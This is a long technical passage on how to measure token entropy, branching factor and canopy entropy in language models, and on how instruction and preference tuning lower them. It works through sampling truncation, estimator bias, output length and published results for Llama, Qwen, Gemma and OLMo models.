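Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, often 90%, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The entropy is 2.24 bits and the varentropy is 7.44 bits². Keeping the top 90% leaves only the first three tokens, with probabilities 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111. Entropy falls by 45% to 1.22 bits, while varentropy falls by 88% to 0.89 bits². Varentropy falls more because the hundred rare tokens accounted for about 80% of it, despite having only a tenth of the total probability.

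Truncation can hide a real difference between the models. If fine-tuning removed the hundred rare tokens and left the other three in the same proportions, entropy would fall by one bit. But if both models were truncated at 90%, their entropy and varentropy would be identical.

Truncation can also exaggerate a small difference in entropy. With two possible tokens at probabilities 0.89 and 0.11, the entropy is 0.50 bits, and at 0.91 and 0.09 it is 0.44 bits. Truncation at 90% keeps both tokens in the first case but only one in the second, which reduces the second entropy to zero and increases the difference from 0.06 to 0.50 bits.

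The safest main measurement uses temperature 1 and all the logits for both models. In the calibration study, lowering a base model's temperature from 1 to as little as 0.8 reduced entropy and raised log loss, as instruction tuning generally did. An analyst who compared a base model at temperature 1 with a fine-tuned model at 0.8 would therefore mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of training. To measure what users will see, the analyst can repeat the measurement with the settings that users have.

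Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs normally produce the same output whatever the model's entropy. The analyst can still compute token entropy along that output, but only for the contexts it contains. In OLMo's greedy continuations, "UK" and "United States" made up 20.0% and 19.8% of all country mentions, compared with 8.4% and 4.3% in the training data. Comparing a greedy sample from a fine-tuned model with a random sample from its base model would therefore suggest collapse even if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

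### When an interface returns only the top probabilities

Commercial interfaces that show only the 20 most likely tokens also truncate the distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* assigns the missing probability to a single extra token, "other". In the example with a hundred rare tokens, the interface would show the three main tokens and 17 of the rare ones, and "other" would have a probability of 0.083. This lowers the calculated entropy from 2.24 to 1.71 bits and the varentropy from 7.44 to 2.36 bits².

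The lost entropy is the uncertainty about which hidden token would come next. Here 83 equally likely tokens share a probability of 0.083, so the loss is 0.083 × log₂ 83 = 0.53 bits. The analyst can't see how many hidden tokens there are, but can still bound the entropy. No hidden token can be more likely than the twentieth visible one, which has a probability of 0.001, so at least 83 tokens must share the missing probability and the entropy must be at least 2.24 bits. If the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, the entropy can be at most 3.13 bits, which happens when the missing probability is spread evenly over all the hidden tokens. That even spread would also put the varentropy at about 30 bits², four times the true value. When the possible ranges for two models overlap, the analyst can't tell from the top 20 probabilities which model has the higher entropy.

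The returned probabilities are also incomplete when an answer has several tokens. If a model picks the Queen of Hearts, the interface returns alternatives to each token in that answer, but not the probabilities of what would have followed those alternatives, so the analyst can't compute the entropy over all possible cards from this one answer.

### Prompts and chat templates

Small changes in a prompt's wording can raise or lower entropy. *Certain but not Probable?* gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests for a random outcome, with and without a phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". When the request was to pick a playing card, adding the phrase raised GPT-4.1's entropy from 2.44 to 3.49 bits but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.29 to 0.06. When the request was to play rock, paper, scissors, it lowered GPT-4.1's from 1.29 to 0.66. Each figure averages only five samples, so the exact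 sizes of these changes are uncertain. Still, analysts should use several wordings of each request, because with only one they can't tell a general change in the model from a reaction to that wording.

The length of the prompt also affects measured diversity. For GPT-Neo continuations of 64 tokens, Wu and Farnia found a shortfall in diversity of 11% after a prefix of 8 tokens and 5% after a prefix of 32. A longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations, so there is less variety for a model to miss. Tightly constrained prompts could therefore make a fine-tuned model look much like its base model even if the two differ greatly on open-ended requests. The prompts should represent the uses the claim covers, and both models should receive the same ones.

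Chat templates make it harder to give both models the same input. A template surrounds each message with markers that show who is speaking, and chat models are fine-tuned on text in this format. Yang and colleagues used the official templates for their fine-tuned models. This tests those models as people use them, but a base model given the plain prompt then receives a different input. Leaving out the template makes the inputs the same, at the expense of giving the chat model a format it wasn't fine-tuned on. Running the chat model with and without the template shows how much of the difference comes from the template. It also helps to check that the base model is attempting the task, since it may respond to a question by writing more questions.

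### Models with different tokenisers

A fine-tuned model usually keeps its base model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Comparisons between model families, or with a model whose developer has added tokens, are harder because a token doesn't cover the same amount of text in both models. If the added tokens reduce the number of tokens in a text by 8.1% and its total entropy stays the same, entropy per token rises by about 9%, although the text is no more varied. Dividing total entropy by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this problem.

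Adding tokens can also allow the same text to be tokenized in two ways. When Zhao and colleagues added supertokens without filtering out fragments such as a space followed by a zero, the model split its probability between the new token and the old pair of tokens. Early in training, its outputs grew 25% longer and its average accuracy fell from 0.63 to 0.40. If the two tokenizations are equally likely, choosing between them adds 1 bit of token entropy without changing the text.

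A configuration error can look like an effect of training. Among the model families with instruction-tuned versions in the calibration study, tuning seemed to increase calibration error only in Llama 3. Cao and colleagues suspected an unresolved problem with the tokeniser settings, which others had also encountered. Inspecting the exact tokens each model receives is an easy check to make before interpreting a surprising result.

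### Whether entropy rises or falls along a text

The calibration study found that entropy per token rises as a base model generates text, but Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor, the exponential of entropy per token, usually falls. Both studies used temperature 1 and included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, so neither temperature nor the choice of models explains the conflict.

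Truncation probably explains part of it. Yang and colleagues kept the top 90% of probability, both to draw tokens and to compute entropy, while the calibration study used the full distribution. Cao and colleagues think that entropy rises because a model occasionally draws a rare token and then has to continue from a context unlike its training data. In their simplified model of this process, each token has a probability q of derailing the text, and derailed text has C more entropy per token. Expected entropy after t tokens is then:

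H_t = H_0 + C · [1 − (1 − q)^t]

Truncation makes q much smaller. In the example with a hundred rare tokens, full sampling draws one 10% of the time. If every position looked like this, 88% of outputs would contain a rare token in the first 20, while sampling from the top 90% would never draw one. Computing entropy from the truncated probabilities would also hide much of the increase in any text that did derail.

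But if q is zero, the formula gives constant entropy, so truncation can explain why the rise disappears but not why entropy falls. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's own text, which increasingly narrows what can come next. They also found that inserting unexpected text raises the branching factor again. This fits the calibration study's explanation, since a rare token is unexpected text that the model itself produced.

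The prompts may account for some of the rest. In the calibration study, each model had already read 128 tokens of a human passage, so much of the early narrowing could have happened before measurement began. Yang and colleagues used tasks such as exam questions, news writing and stories, and measured from the start of the answer.

A direct test would use one base model and one set of prompts, generate texts with and without truncation, and compute each text's entropy from both the truncated logits and all the logits. If entropy computed from all the logits still fell over the course of the truncated texts, the fall would come from the texts rather than the calculation. In either case, entropy depends on position, so a fine-tuned model that writes longer answers can have a different average because more of its tokens come late. Comparing the two models at the same positions removes this effect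 of length.

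## Combining token values into a figure for whole outputs

Token entropy describes one position, but most claims about predictability and variety concern whole outputs. An analyst can sum or average the token entropies within each output, or pool them across outputs. One method can show a rise in entropy where another shows a fall, mainly because fine-tuning often changes output length.

### From positions to complete outputs

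The realised entropy of an output is the sum of its token entropies:

S = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N

N is the number of tokens in the output, including the special token that ends it. The average realised entropy of outputs sampled from the model estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over complete outputs.

Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "No" or "No thanks", each with probability 1/3. The entropy of the complete outputs is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The first token is "Yes" with probability 1/3 and "No" with probability 2/3, which gives a token entropy of 0.918 bits. After "Yes" the output always ends, which adds no entropy. After "No" the model is equally likely to end or to add "thanks", which adds 1 bit. Summing the token entropies along each output gives a realised entropy of 0.918 bits for "Yes" and 1.918 bits for each of the other two. The average over the three outputs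 is again 1.585 bits.

The two figures match because of the chain rule for entropy. The entropy of a sequence equals the entropy of its first token, plus the expected entropy of the second token given the first, and so on:

H(Y) = Σ_t E[H_t] = E[Σ_t H_t] = E[S]

To apply the rule to outputs of different lengths, Yang and colleagues treat a finished output as if it repeated the end token up to a fixed length. The repeated tokens are certain, so they add no entropy. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, do the same and call E[S] canopy entropy. They picture generation as a tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is one complete output. If there are several prompts, they also average over the prompts.

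Canopy entropy includes uncertainty about when the output will end:

canopy entropy = H(N) + H(Y | N)

In the example, "Yes" and "No" are two tokens long, counting the end token, and "No thanks" is three. The entropy of the length is 0.918 bits. Two-thirds of the time the length is two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the text. Two-thirds of 1 bit gives the remaining 0.667 bits.

### Four summaries and the effect of length

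Canopy entropy is a total, so it tends to grow as outputs get longer. Two other measures divide by length, but in different ways:

branching factor = exp(E[S / N])

generation perplexity = exp(E[S] / E[N])

The ratio S/N is the entropy rate of one output. Branching factor averages this rate over outputs, giving each output equal weight. Generation perplexity divides total entropy by total length, so longer outputs count more. It differs from ordinary perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a fixed text. Cheng and colleagues also define the length–entropy correlation, which they calculate by correlating N with S/N among outputs to the same prompt, then averaging over prompts.

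These measures usually use natural logarithms, so this example is in nats. Suppose half of a model's outputs have 10 tokens with an average entropy of 2 nats per token, and half have 100 tokens with an average of 0.5 nats per token. Multiplying length by average entropy gives realised entropies of 20 and 50 nats.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy entropy | (20 + 50) / 2 | 35 nats | How uncertain is the complete output? |
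| Branching factor | exp((2 + 0.5) / 2) | 3.5 | How many next tokens are effectively available in a typical output? |
| Generation perplexity | exp(35 / 55) | 1.9 | How many are effectively available at a typical token? |
| Length–entropy correlation | Corr(N, S/N) | −1 | Do longer outputs have more or less entropy per token? |

Generation perplexity is lower here because 91% of the tokens are in the long, predictable outputs. The gap between the two measures has an exact form:

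ln(generation perplexity) = ln(branching factor) + Cov(N, S/N) / E[N]

Dividing the example's covariance of −33.75 by the mean length of 55 gives −0.61, which is 0.64 minus 1.25. If all outputs had the same length, the two measures would be equal.

Suppose that fine-tuning raises the share of long outputs from 50% to 90% but leaves the entropy of both long and short outputs unchanged. Canopy entropy rises from 35 to 47 nats, but branching factor falls from 3.5 to 1.9 and generation perplexity from 1.9 to 1.7. A report that gave only one of these figures could suggest that entropy rose or that it fell, depending on the figure chosen. The output lengths show that the model has only started writing long outputs more often.

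Output length can dominate real measurements too. Cheng and colleagues tested three model families on four tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 100 outputs per prompt. On mathematics problems, the base model Gemma-3-12B had a canopy entropy of 487 nats when given only the question, and 2,560 nats when the prompt also contained five worked examples, even though its branching factor fell from 4.98 to 3.53. The published figures imply that the average output grew from about 320 to 1,900 tokens. With worked examples in the prompt, base models often wrote further questions and answers, so much of the added entropy was probably unrelated to the original problem.

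Yang and colleagues reduced the effect of length by comparing reasoning models, which write long solutions before answering, with ordinary instruction-tuned models over the same number of tokens. The reasoning models had lower branching factors at every length tested, so their longer outputs can't fully explain the difference. However, the content may still differ at the same length, since after 50 tokens one model may have finished its answer while another is still restating the question.

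Published branching factors may not be comparable even when they have the same name. Yang and colleagues' formal definition divides by a fixed maximum length. In the example with 10-token and 100-token outputs, a maximum of 100 gives a branching factor of exp(0.35) = 1.4, and a maximum of 4,000 gives 1.01. Their estimator divides by each output's actual length, which gives 3.5. Cheng and colleagues' formal definition excludes uncertainty about length, but their estimator includes it. For the "Yes", "No" and "No thanks" outputs, the definition gives 0.333 bits per token and the estimator gives 0.686. This second discrepancy should matter less for long outputs, where uncertainty about length is usually a small part of the total.

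Papers also differ in how they average over prompts. Yang and colleagues compute a branching factor for each prompt and then average these factors, while Cheng and colleagues average the entropy rates and then take the exponential. For two prompts with rates of 0 and 2 nats, the first method gives 4.2 and the second gives 2.7. An analyst should therefore recompute the measure for both models with one formula instead of comparing values from different papers.

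### Interpreting the length–entropy correlation

Prompts differ in how long and open-ended their answers are, so pooling outputs from all prompts could produce a correlation that is absent within any single prompt. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by computing a correlation for each prompt. They apply the inverse hyperbolic tangent to each correlation, because correlations cannot go beyond 1 or −1, then average the results and convert the average back to a correlation.

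A negative correlation between output length and average token entropy may mean that longer outputs become more predictable or redundant, but an uncertain opening can also produce it. If the first token has 5 nats of entropy and every later token has 1, an output of 10 tokens averages 1.4 nats and one of 100 tokens averages 1.04. The average falls with length even though the tokens after the first are equally uncertain in both outputs.

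The sign of the correlation can also depend on how the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. For the Llama-3.1-8B base model writing stories, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 when they kept the 100 most likely tokens at each step and +0.20 when they kept the 5,000 most likely. One possible reason is the derailment that Cao and colleagues described, in which a rare token leads to text with higher entropy. If derailed outputs also tend to be longer, they would push the correlation upwards.

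The cut-off also affected totals. For the Qwen3-8B base model completing sentences, canopy entropy was 826 nats with a list of 100 tokens and 1,926 nats with a list of 5,000. For the instruction-tuned version, it rose only from 112 to 114 nats. The shorter list therefore missed more than half of the base model's measured entropy and almost none of the tuned model's, which made the two models look more alike than they were.

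### Two estimators of realised entropy

An analyst can estimate canopy entropy by computing the full token entropy at each step and adding the results. A method that needs less computation adds the surprisals of the sampled tokens, which gives the output's negative log-probability. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) describes this second method as the general practice in research on uncertainty in generated text. Both methods average over sampled outputs, and both are unbiased.

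For a single output, the two sums differ by

D = Σ_t (s_t − H_t)

where s_t is the surprisal of the drawn token. Given the text so far, s_t has mean H_t, so each difference has mean zero. Its variance is the varentropy V_t, by definition. The differences at two positions are also uncorrelated. By the time the program draws the later token, the earlier difference is already fixed, and the later one still averages zero. Yang and colleagues use this argument to show that the variance of D is the sum of the variances at each step. For outputs of a fixed length, substituting varentropy gives:

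Var(D) = Σ_t E[V_t]

Varentropy measures how far the sum of token surprisals is likely to stray from realised entropy, which adds up the entropy of the full distribution at each position. Suppose every position in a 100-token output has probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Realised entropy is 175 bits, and the surprisal sum differs from it by a standard deviation of 8.3 bits. If each position instead has one token at 0.8 and 1,024 alternatives that share the remaining 0.2 equally, realised entropy is 272 bits and the standard deviation is 48 bits. Fine-tuning that removes a long tail of unlikely tokens therefore makes the surprisal sum a more accurate estimate, so an analyst may need more samples from the base model than from the tuned one.

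A larger D does not always make the surprisal sum a worse estimator. In the "Yes", "No" and "No thanks" example, each complete output has the same probability, so the surprisal sum is always 1.585 bits. When the program draws "Yes", the high surprisal of that token exactly offsets the lack of later uncertainty. Realised entropy is 0.918 bits for "Yes" and 1.918 bits for the other two outputs. The average varentropy is 0.222 bits², but here all of this variance is in the full-entropy estimator.

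Yang and colleagues justify the cheap method for long outputs with a theorem adapted from Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024). For any ε greater than zero, as the length N grows,

P( | −(1/N) log p(y) − S/N | < ε ) → 1

The proof assumes that the variance at each step is at most some constant C. The variance of D is then at most NC, so the variance of D/N is at most C/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable can be far from its mean, then bounds the probability of an error of at least ε by C/(Nε²).

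Unlike the classical version, the theorem does not require later text to resemble earlier text statistically, but it guarantees little at practical lengths. With the smaller of Yang and colleagues' example limits on log-probabilities, C is 4,096, and the bound for an error of 0.1 is useless for outputs of 400,000 tokens or fewer. Measured varentropy gives a much better bound. At 0.69 bits² per token, an output of about 1,400 tokens has at most a 5% chance of an error of 0.1 bits per token or more.

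When Yang and colleagues checked outputs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two averages stayed close, and the spread shrank quickly over the first ten tokens. An instruction-tuned model is a favourable case because its varentropy is probably low, so a check on the base model would be more informative.

The theorem also concerns entropy per token, not total entropy. As outputs get longer, the standard deviation of D per token shrinks, but the standard deviation of total D grows with the square root of length. Longer outputs therefore help in estimating branching factor but not canopy entropy, which takes more samples to estimate.

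When output length varies, the surprisal method can also give a slightly different branching factor from the entropy method, however many outputs the analyst samples. The proof fixes the length in advance, but the estimator divides by each output's actual length. For the three short answers, dividing each surprisal sum by its length gives an average of 0.704 bits per token, compared with 0.686 using token entropies. Yang and colleagues combine the two methods, computing full entropies for outputs below a threshold length and surprisals for the rest.

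They do not use full entropies throughout because of the computation and memory that long outputs require. An analyst can reduce memory use by adding each step's entropy to a running total and then discarding the probabilities, as Cheng and colleagues' algorithm does. This makes the full-entropy method a sensible default for an openly released model. Recording the surprisals as well takes almost no extra computation or memory, and a large gap between average surprisal and average entropy over many outputs would suggest a mistake, such as computing the two from differently truncated probabilities.

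### Whether sampling underestimates entropy

Yang and colleagues warn that averaging the surprisals of sampled tokens systematically underestimates entropy when there are few samples, because the samples miss unlikely tokens. This contradicts their proof, which relies on the estimate being unbiased at each position for any number of samples. The surprisal estimate they recommend for long outputs is also the same calculation.

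Small samples usually give an estimate that is too low. If one token has probability 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is 0.081 bits. In 20 draws, there is an 82% chance of never seeing the rare token, and the estimate is then 0.015 bits. If the rare token does appear, the estimate is at least 0.346 bits, more than four times the true value. These occasional overestimates are large enough to make the estimate correct on average.

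The warning is based on an experiment in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered exam questions and the estimated entropy rose as the number of samples grew from 4 to 64. Skew can cause such a rise, because larger sets of samples are more likely to include rare tokens. To distinguish skew from bias, an analyst would draw many separate sets of 4 samples and many of 64, then compare the average estimate for each size. The two averages would agree if there were no bias.

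Other calculations are biased. Some analysts estimate entropy from how often each output appears in the sample, ignoring the model's probabilities. This estimate is too low on average. With 64 samples it can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits, however varied the model's outputs are, and it tends to rise as the sample grows. Exponentiating an entropy rate to get a branching factor creates an upward bias, because an overestimate of the rate raises the result by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If the estimated rate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the branching factor is about 5% too high on average.

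Aichberger and colleagues studied the number of samples needed. They created 2,000 artificial distributions with 20 possible tokens and outputs of four tokens, small enough to compute the true entropy. Estimates from few samples varied widely, and sampling at a lower temperature made them vary more. They also derived a number of samples that is always sufficient when sampling from the model itself:

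M ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

Here M is the number of outputs, a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities an output can have, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If log-probabilities span 50 nats, an estimate within 1 nat with 95% confidence requires about 4,600 outputs in the worst case. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 nats, about 100 outputs give similar precision.

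To reduce this computation, Aichberger and colleagues propose using the surprisal of the output from greedy decoding instead. This approximates the surprisal of the most likely output, which is never greater than the entropy. This measure performed well at their task of identifying wrong answers to factual and mathematical questions, but it can't replace entropy in a before-and-after comparison. If the most likely output has probability 0.5, its surprisal is 1 bit whether the remaining probability is on one other output or split evenly among a million. The entropy is 1 bit in the first case and about 11 bits in the second.

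### When to report distributions and curves

An average doesn't show how entropy is distributed across tokens. Ten tokens with 0.5 nats each have the same mean as nine with zero entropy and one with 5 nats. Fine-tuning could change one pattern into the other without affecting canopy entropy, branching factor or generation perplexity.

In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared the distributions of token entropies in correct and fabricated answers to questions. After they removed the difference in means, the distributions still differed in ways that helped identify fabrication. Their detection score uses the highest token entropy in an answer as well as the mean. The study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, but it shows that a mean can discard information that matters in practice.

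To compare two models, an analyst can plot a curve for each showing the share of tokens with entropy below each value. The largest vertical gap between the curves, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, summarises the difference. For the two ten-token outputs it is 0.9, although their mean entropies are equal. The usual significance test for this distance assumes independent observations, but tokens from the same output are not independent. Pooling tokens also gives long outputs more weight, as generation perplexity does. Weighting each token by one over the length of its output gives every output equal weight.

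A distribution is most useful for telling whether fine-tuning changed many tokens slightly or a few tokens greatly. To tell whether the change occurs at the start of the output or later, the analyst needs a curve of entropy by position. Yang and colleagues calculated branching factor over every five tokens and smoothed the result. Cheng and colleagues plotted a running average from the start of each output, which responds slowly to later changes. If 100 tokens have 2 nats each and the next 20 have none, the running average at token 120 is still 1.67 nats.

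Curves of entropy by token position can also fall because some outputs end before others. In the example with 10-token and 100-token outputs, suppose entropy stays near each group's average throughout. The overall curve is near 1.25 nats for the first 10 tokens and drops to 0.5 at token 11, when only the long outputs remain, even though no individual output became more predictable. Cheng and colleagues show the number of unfinished outputs below their curves, which helps readers notice this effect. Plotting separate curves for outputs of similar length avoids most of it.

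### Output limits and uncertainty across prompts

Researchers usually set a maximum output length, so their measurements leave out the entropy of any text beyond it. In the same example, a limit of 50 tokens would lower canopy entropy from 35 to 22.5 nats and raise generation perplexity from 1.9 to 2.1. Branching factor would stay at 3.5 if entropy were constant along each output. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and an output can end only when the end token is among them. A small k may therefore make more outputs reach the limit.

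Cheng and colleagues limited outputs to 4,000 tokens. At most 0.12% of outputs from any instruction-tuned model reached the limit on any task, compared with up to 4.32% for base models. They conclude that the resulting error is small, but the error also depends on how much longer those outputs would have been. The 4.32% came from Gemma-3-12B writing code, where measured canopy entropy was 492 nats. If those outputs had continued for another 1,000 tokens at 1 nat each, canopy entropy would have been about 43 nats higher. Because the limit mostly affects base models, it can make a fall in canopy entropy after fine-tuning look smaller than it is. Doubling the limit for a subset of prompts would show whether it affects the result.

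Sampling many outputs from a few prompts can make an estimate look more precise than it is. With P prompts and M outputs for each, the variance of the estimated canopy entropy is

(1/P) · Var(prompt means) + (1/(PM)) · (average variance within a prompt)

Suppose the prompt means have a standard deviation of 20 nats, and outputs to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 15 nats. With 100 prompts and 100 outputs each, the standard error of the overall mean is 2.0 nats. Treating all 10,000 outputs as independent would give 0.25 nats, which is eight times too small. Sampling ten times as many outputs per prompt would leave the standard error at 2.0, while using ten times as many prompts would reduce it to 0.63.

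Cheng and colleagues account for this with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. They drew 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and kept each prompt's outputs together. They recalculated the measures, repeated the process 2,000 times and used the standard deviation of the results as the standard error. To compare two models, the analyst should use the same prompts for both in each round and record the difference. Prompts that produce high entropy in both models then add less noise to the comparison.

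Bootstrapping can't make up for a narrow set of prompts. Yang and colleagues' story-writing task used 11 plots, with 50 outputs for each prompt. Even many more outputs from those plots would provide limited evidence about how the models would write other stories.

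## Reading a fall in entropy after instruction and preference tuning

Instruction and preference tuning usually lower entropy per token, often by more than half. Researchers have measured this fall in several model families, but its cause is harder to establish because tuning changes a model's probabilities, prompt format and answer length at once. Developers also usually apply several training methods in a row.

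### The size of the fall

Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered exam questions, wrote news articles and stories, wrote on a topic while avoiding banned words, and continued strings of random tokens. The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 with a top-p of 0.9.

The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times higher than those of the tuned models. At the start of an output, the difference could be tenfold, about 12 compared with 1.2. The branching factor is the exponential of entropy, so dividing it by two to five lowers entropy by 1.0 to 2.3 bits per token. A fall from 12 to 1.2 lowers entropy from 3.58 to 0.26 bits. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 95.5% and 4.5% has an entropy of 0.26 bits.

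With so few likely alternatives, sampling settings should matter less. The researchers tested this on science and mathematics questions by raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and sampling from all tokens instead of only the top 90% of probability. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base model Llama-3-70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its tuned version. They reported that tuned models typically lost under 10%, but one of the three they tested, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lost about a fifth of its accuracy, falling from 63.0% to 50.5%. Its base model's accuracy fell from 54.0% to 37.0%.

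The gap between base and tuned models also depends on the task and settings. On exam questions at a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the 70-billion-parameter base model and 1.28 for the tuned one. The lower temperature had already removed much of the base model's entropy, and exam questions leave less room for variation than stories do.

To compare tuning with other influences, Yang and colleagues also varied model size, model generation and the amount of information in the prompt. For each variable, they averaged the branching factor at every setting, took the absolute differences between settings, and divided by the total for all four variables. Tuning's share was nearly 80% or more on every task. These shares depend on the settings chosen, since a wider range of model sizes would probably have increased size's share.

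### Narrowing that does not require tuning

The branching factor usually falls as a model generates text, in both tuned and untuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a random string, which gives the model no topic to continue. A low value late in an answer is therefore not a sign of tuning.

To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue from there, so it wrote the 31st token after random text instead of its own. They did the same with 60 tokens, using three pairs of base and tuned models.

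In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped after the random tokens, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. It stayed lower and fell faster in the tuned models. The result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less clear. Its branching factor was only about 1.1 to 1.4 throughout, so sampling noise could noticeably change the shape of the curve.

The experiment shows that narrowing can occur without tuning and that the preceding text can reverse it. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the model reading its own output, but the random tokens were incoherent as well as not generated by the model, and either property could have raised the branching factor. A run with a coherent human-written passage of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

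A second experiment used interruptions that made sense. Each model received a task, a plan and one message about progress. In a scenario about a warehouse robot, the expected message said that the robot had reached a corridor and its package was stable, while the unexpected one said that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. The branching factor was higher after unexpected messages than after expected ones, and the increase was smallest in the most heavily tuned models. The smaller increase may be partly arithmetic, because a 20% rise adds 1.0 to a branching factor of 5 but only 0.24 to a branching factor of 1.2. Still, an analyst who uses only routine prompts would miss how tuned models respond to surprises.

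Narrowing also makes it harder to compare models whose answers differ in length. Suppose the branching factor is 4 for the first 50 tokens and 2 after that. Over the whole answer, a model that always stops at 50 tokens has a branching factor of 4, while an otherwise identical model that writes 500 tokens has one of 2.1.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing reasoning and instruction-tuned models at equal output lengths. On exam questions, two sizes of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama had lower branching factors than instruction-tuned Llama 3 models from the earliest positions, before the reasoning models' longer outputs could have any effect. The cause could be their training on long solutions, or they may just open every solution with the same stock phrase. Comparing the two groups after removing the first sentence of each output would show how much the openings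 contribute.

### Less entropy per token, sometimes more in total

The results for whole outputs are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues measured the branching factor and canopy entropy for their three models and four tasks, sampling at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens. The table shows the branching factor before and after tuning, followed by the change in canopy entropy.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
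|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 (−27%) | 5.31 → 1.51 (−76%) | 4.98 → 1.15 (−88%) |
| Programming | 2.08 → 1.21 (−61%) | 4.96 → 1.27 (−61%) | 3.24 → 1.04 (−97%) |
| Sentence completion | 4.20 → 1.55 (−86%) | 7.80 → 2.53 (−81%) | 9.49 → 1.71 (−53%) |
| Stories | 4.03 → 2.11 (+2%) | 8.24 → 3.07 (−64%) | 8.68 → 2.16 (+29%) |

The branching factor fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 6% and 82%, and generation perplexity also fell in all 12, by between 4% and 80%. These percentages understate the loss of entropy when the starting value is close to 1, the lowest possible value. The logarithm of the branching factor is the average entropy rate. For Qwen on mathematics, a 6% fall in branching factor corresponds to a fall in entropy rate from 0.21 to 0.15 nats per token, or about 28%. The largest fall in entropy rate is Gemma's on programming, from 1.18 to 0.04 nats per token, or 97%.

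Canopy entropy fell in ten comparisons but rose for Gemma's stories and barely changed for Qwen's. The definition of generation perplexity explains how this can happen:

canopy entropy = average length × ln(generation perplexity)

The published values imply that Gemma's stories grew from an average of about 330 tokens to 1,120, while entropy per token fell 62%, from 2.08 to 0.80 nats. The added length outweighed that fall, so total entropy per story rose 29%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Qwen's stories grew from about 350 to 550 tokens, which almost exactly offset a 35% fall in entropy per token. Their total entropy rose 2%, which is less than its standard error of 3.5 points. Llama's stories shrank from about 660 to 440 tokens and their entropy per token also fell, so their total entropy fell.

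A longer story has more places where the wording can vary, even if the plot is always the same, so higher canopy entropy does not mean that tuned Gemma tells a wider range of stories. The base model's outputs may also be a poor baseline, because base models often treated the prompt as a short passage to continue instead of a request for a story.

Tuning also changed the correlation between length and entropy per token among answers to the same prompt. In the base models, longer outputs usually had less entropy per token. After tuning, the correlation rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, most sharply for Qwen on programming, where it went from −0.41 to 0.61. It fell only for Llama on sentence completion, from −0.26 to −0.29, a change about as large as its standard error. The correlation rose less on stories, where it stayed slightly negative for Gemma and Llama. Two rank correlations, which are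 less sensitive to extreme values, rose in all 12 comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues interpret the rise in the correlation as a gain in efficiency, because long outputs stay informative in tuned models but become redundant in base models. "Informative" here means unpredictable, so a string of random tokens would count as highly informative. The correlation could also rise for other reasons. If a base model sometimes gets stuck repeating itself, it will produce long outputs with low entropy, and teaching it to stop would remove them. A tuned model may also write its longest solutions when it is unsure how to proceed, which would pair length with high entropy. For mathematics and programming, an analyst could test the second explanation by checking whether longer solutions to the same problem are wrong more often.

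### Which training stage lowers entropy

Researchers have disagreed about which stage of training reduces variety. According to Karouzos and colleagues, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks, Dang and colleagues (2025) to SFT in reasoning, and Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) to DPO in storytelling. These findings may all be correct, because the studies covered different tasks.

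Models with published intermediate checkpoints allow a more direct comparison. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor of OLMo-2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3, after each training stage. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. The order reverses whether the DPO percentages are relative to the base model or the SFT model. Even within one model family, the training method alone was not enough to predict which stage would have the larger effect.

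The researchers also measured checkpoints from RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, two open-source projects that had released models tuned in different ways. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF), each applied to the SFT model, lowered it further to about 2.17. SFT reduced entropy by about 0.54 nats per token and either preference method reduced it by a further 0.08, so SFT accounts for roughly 87% of the total fall.

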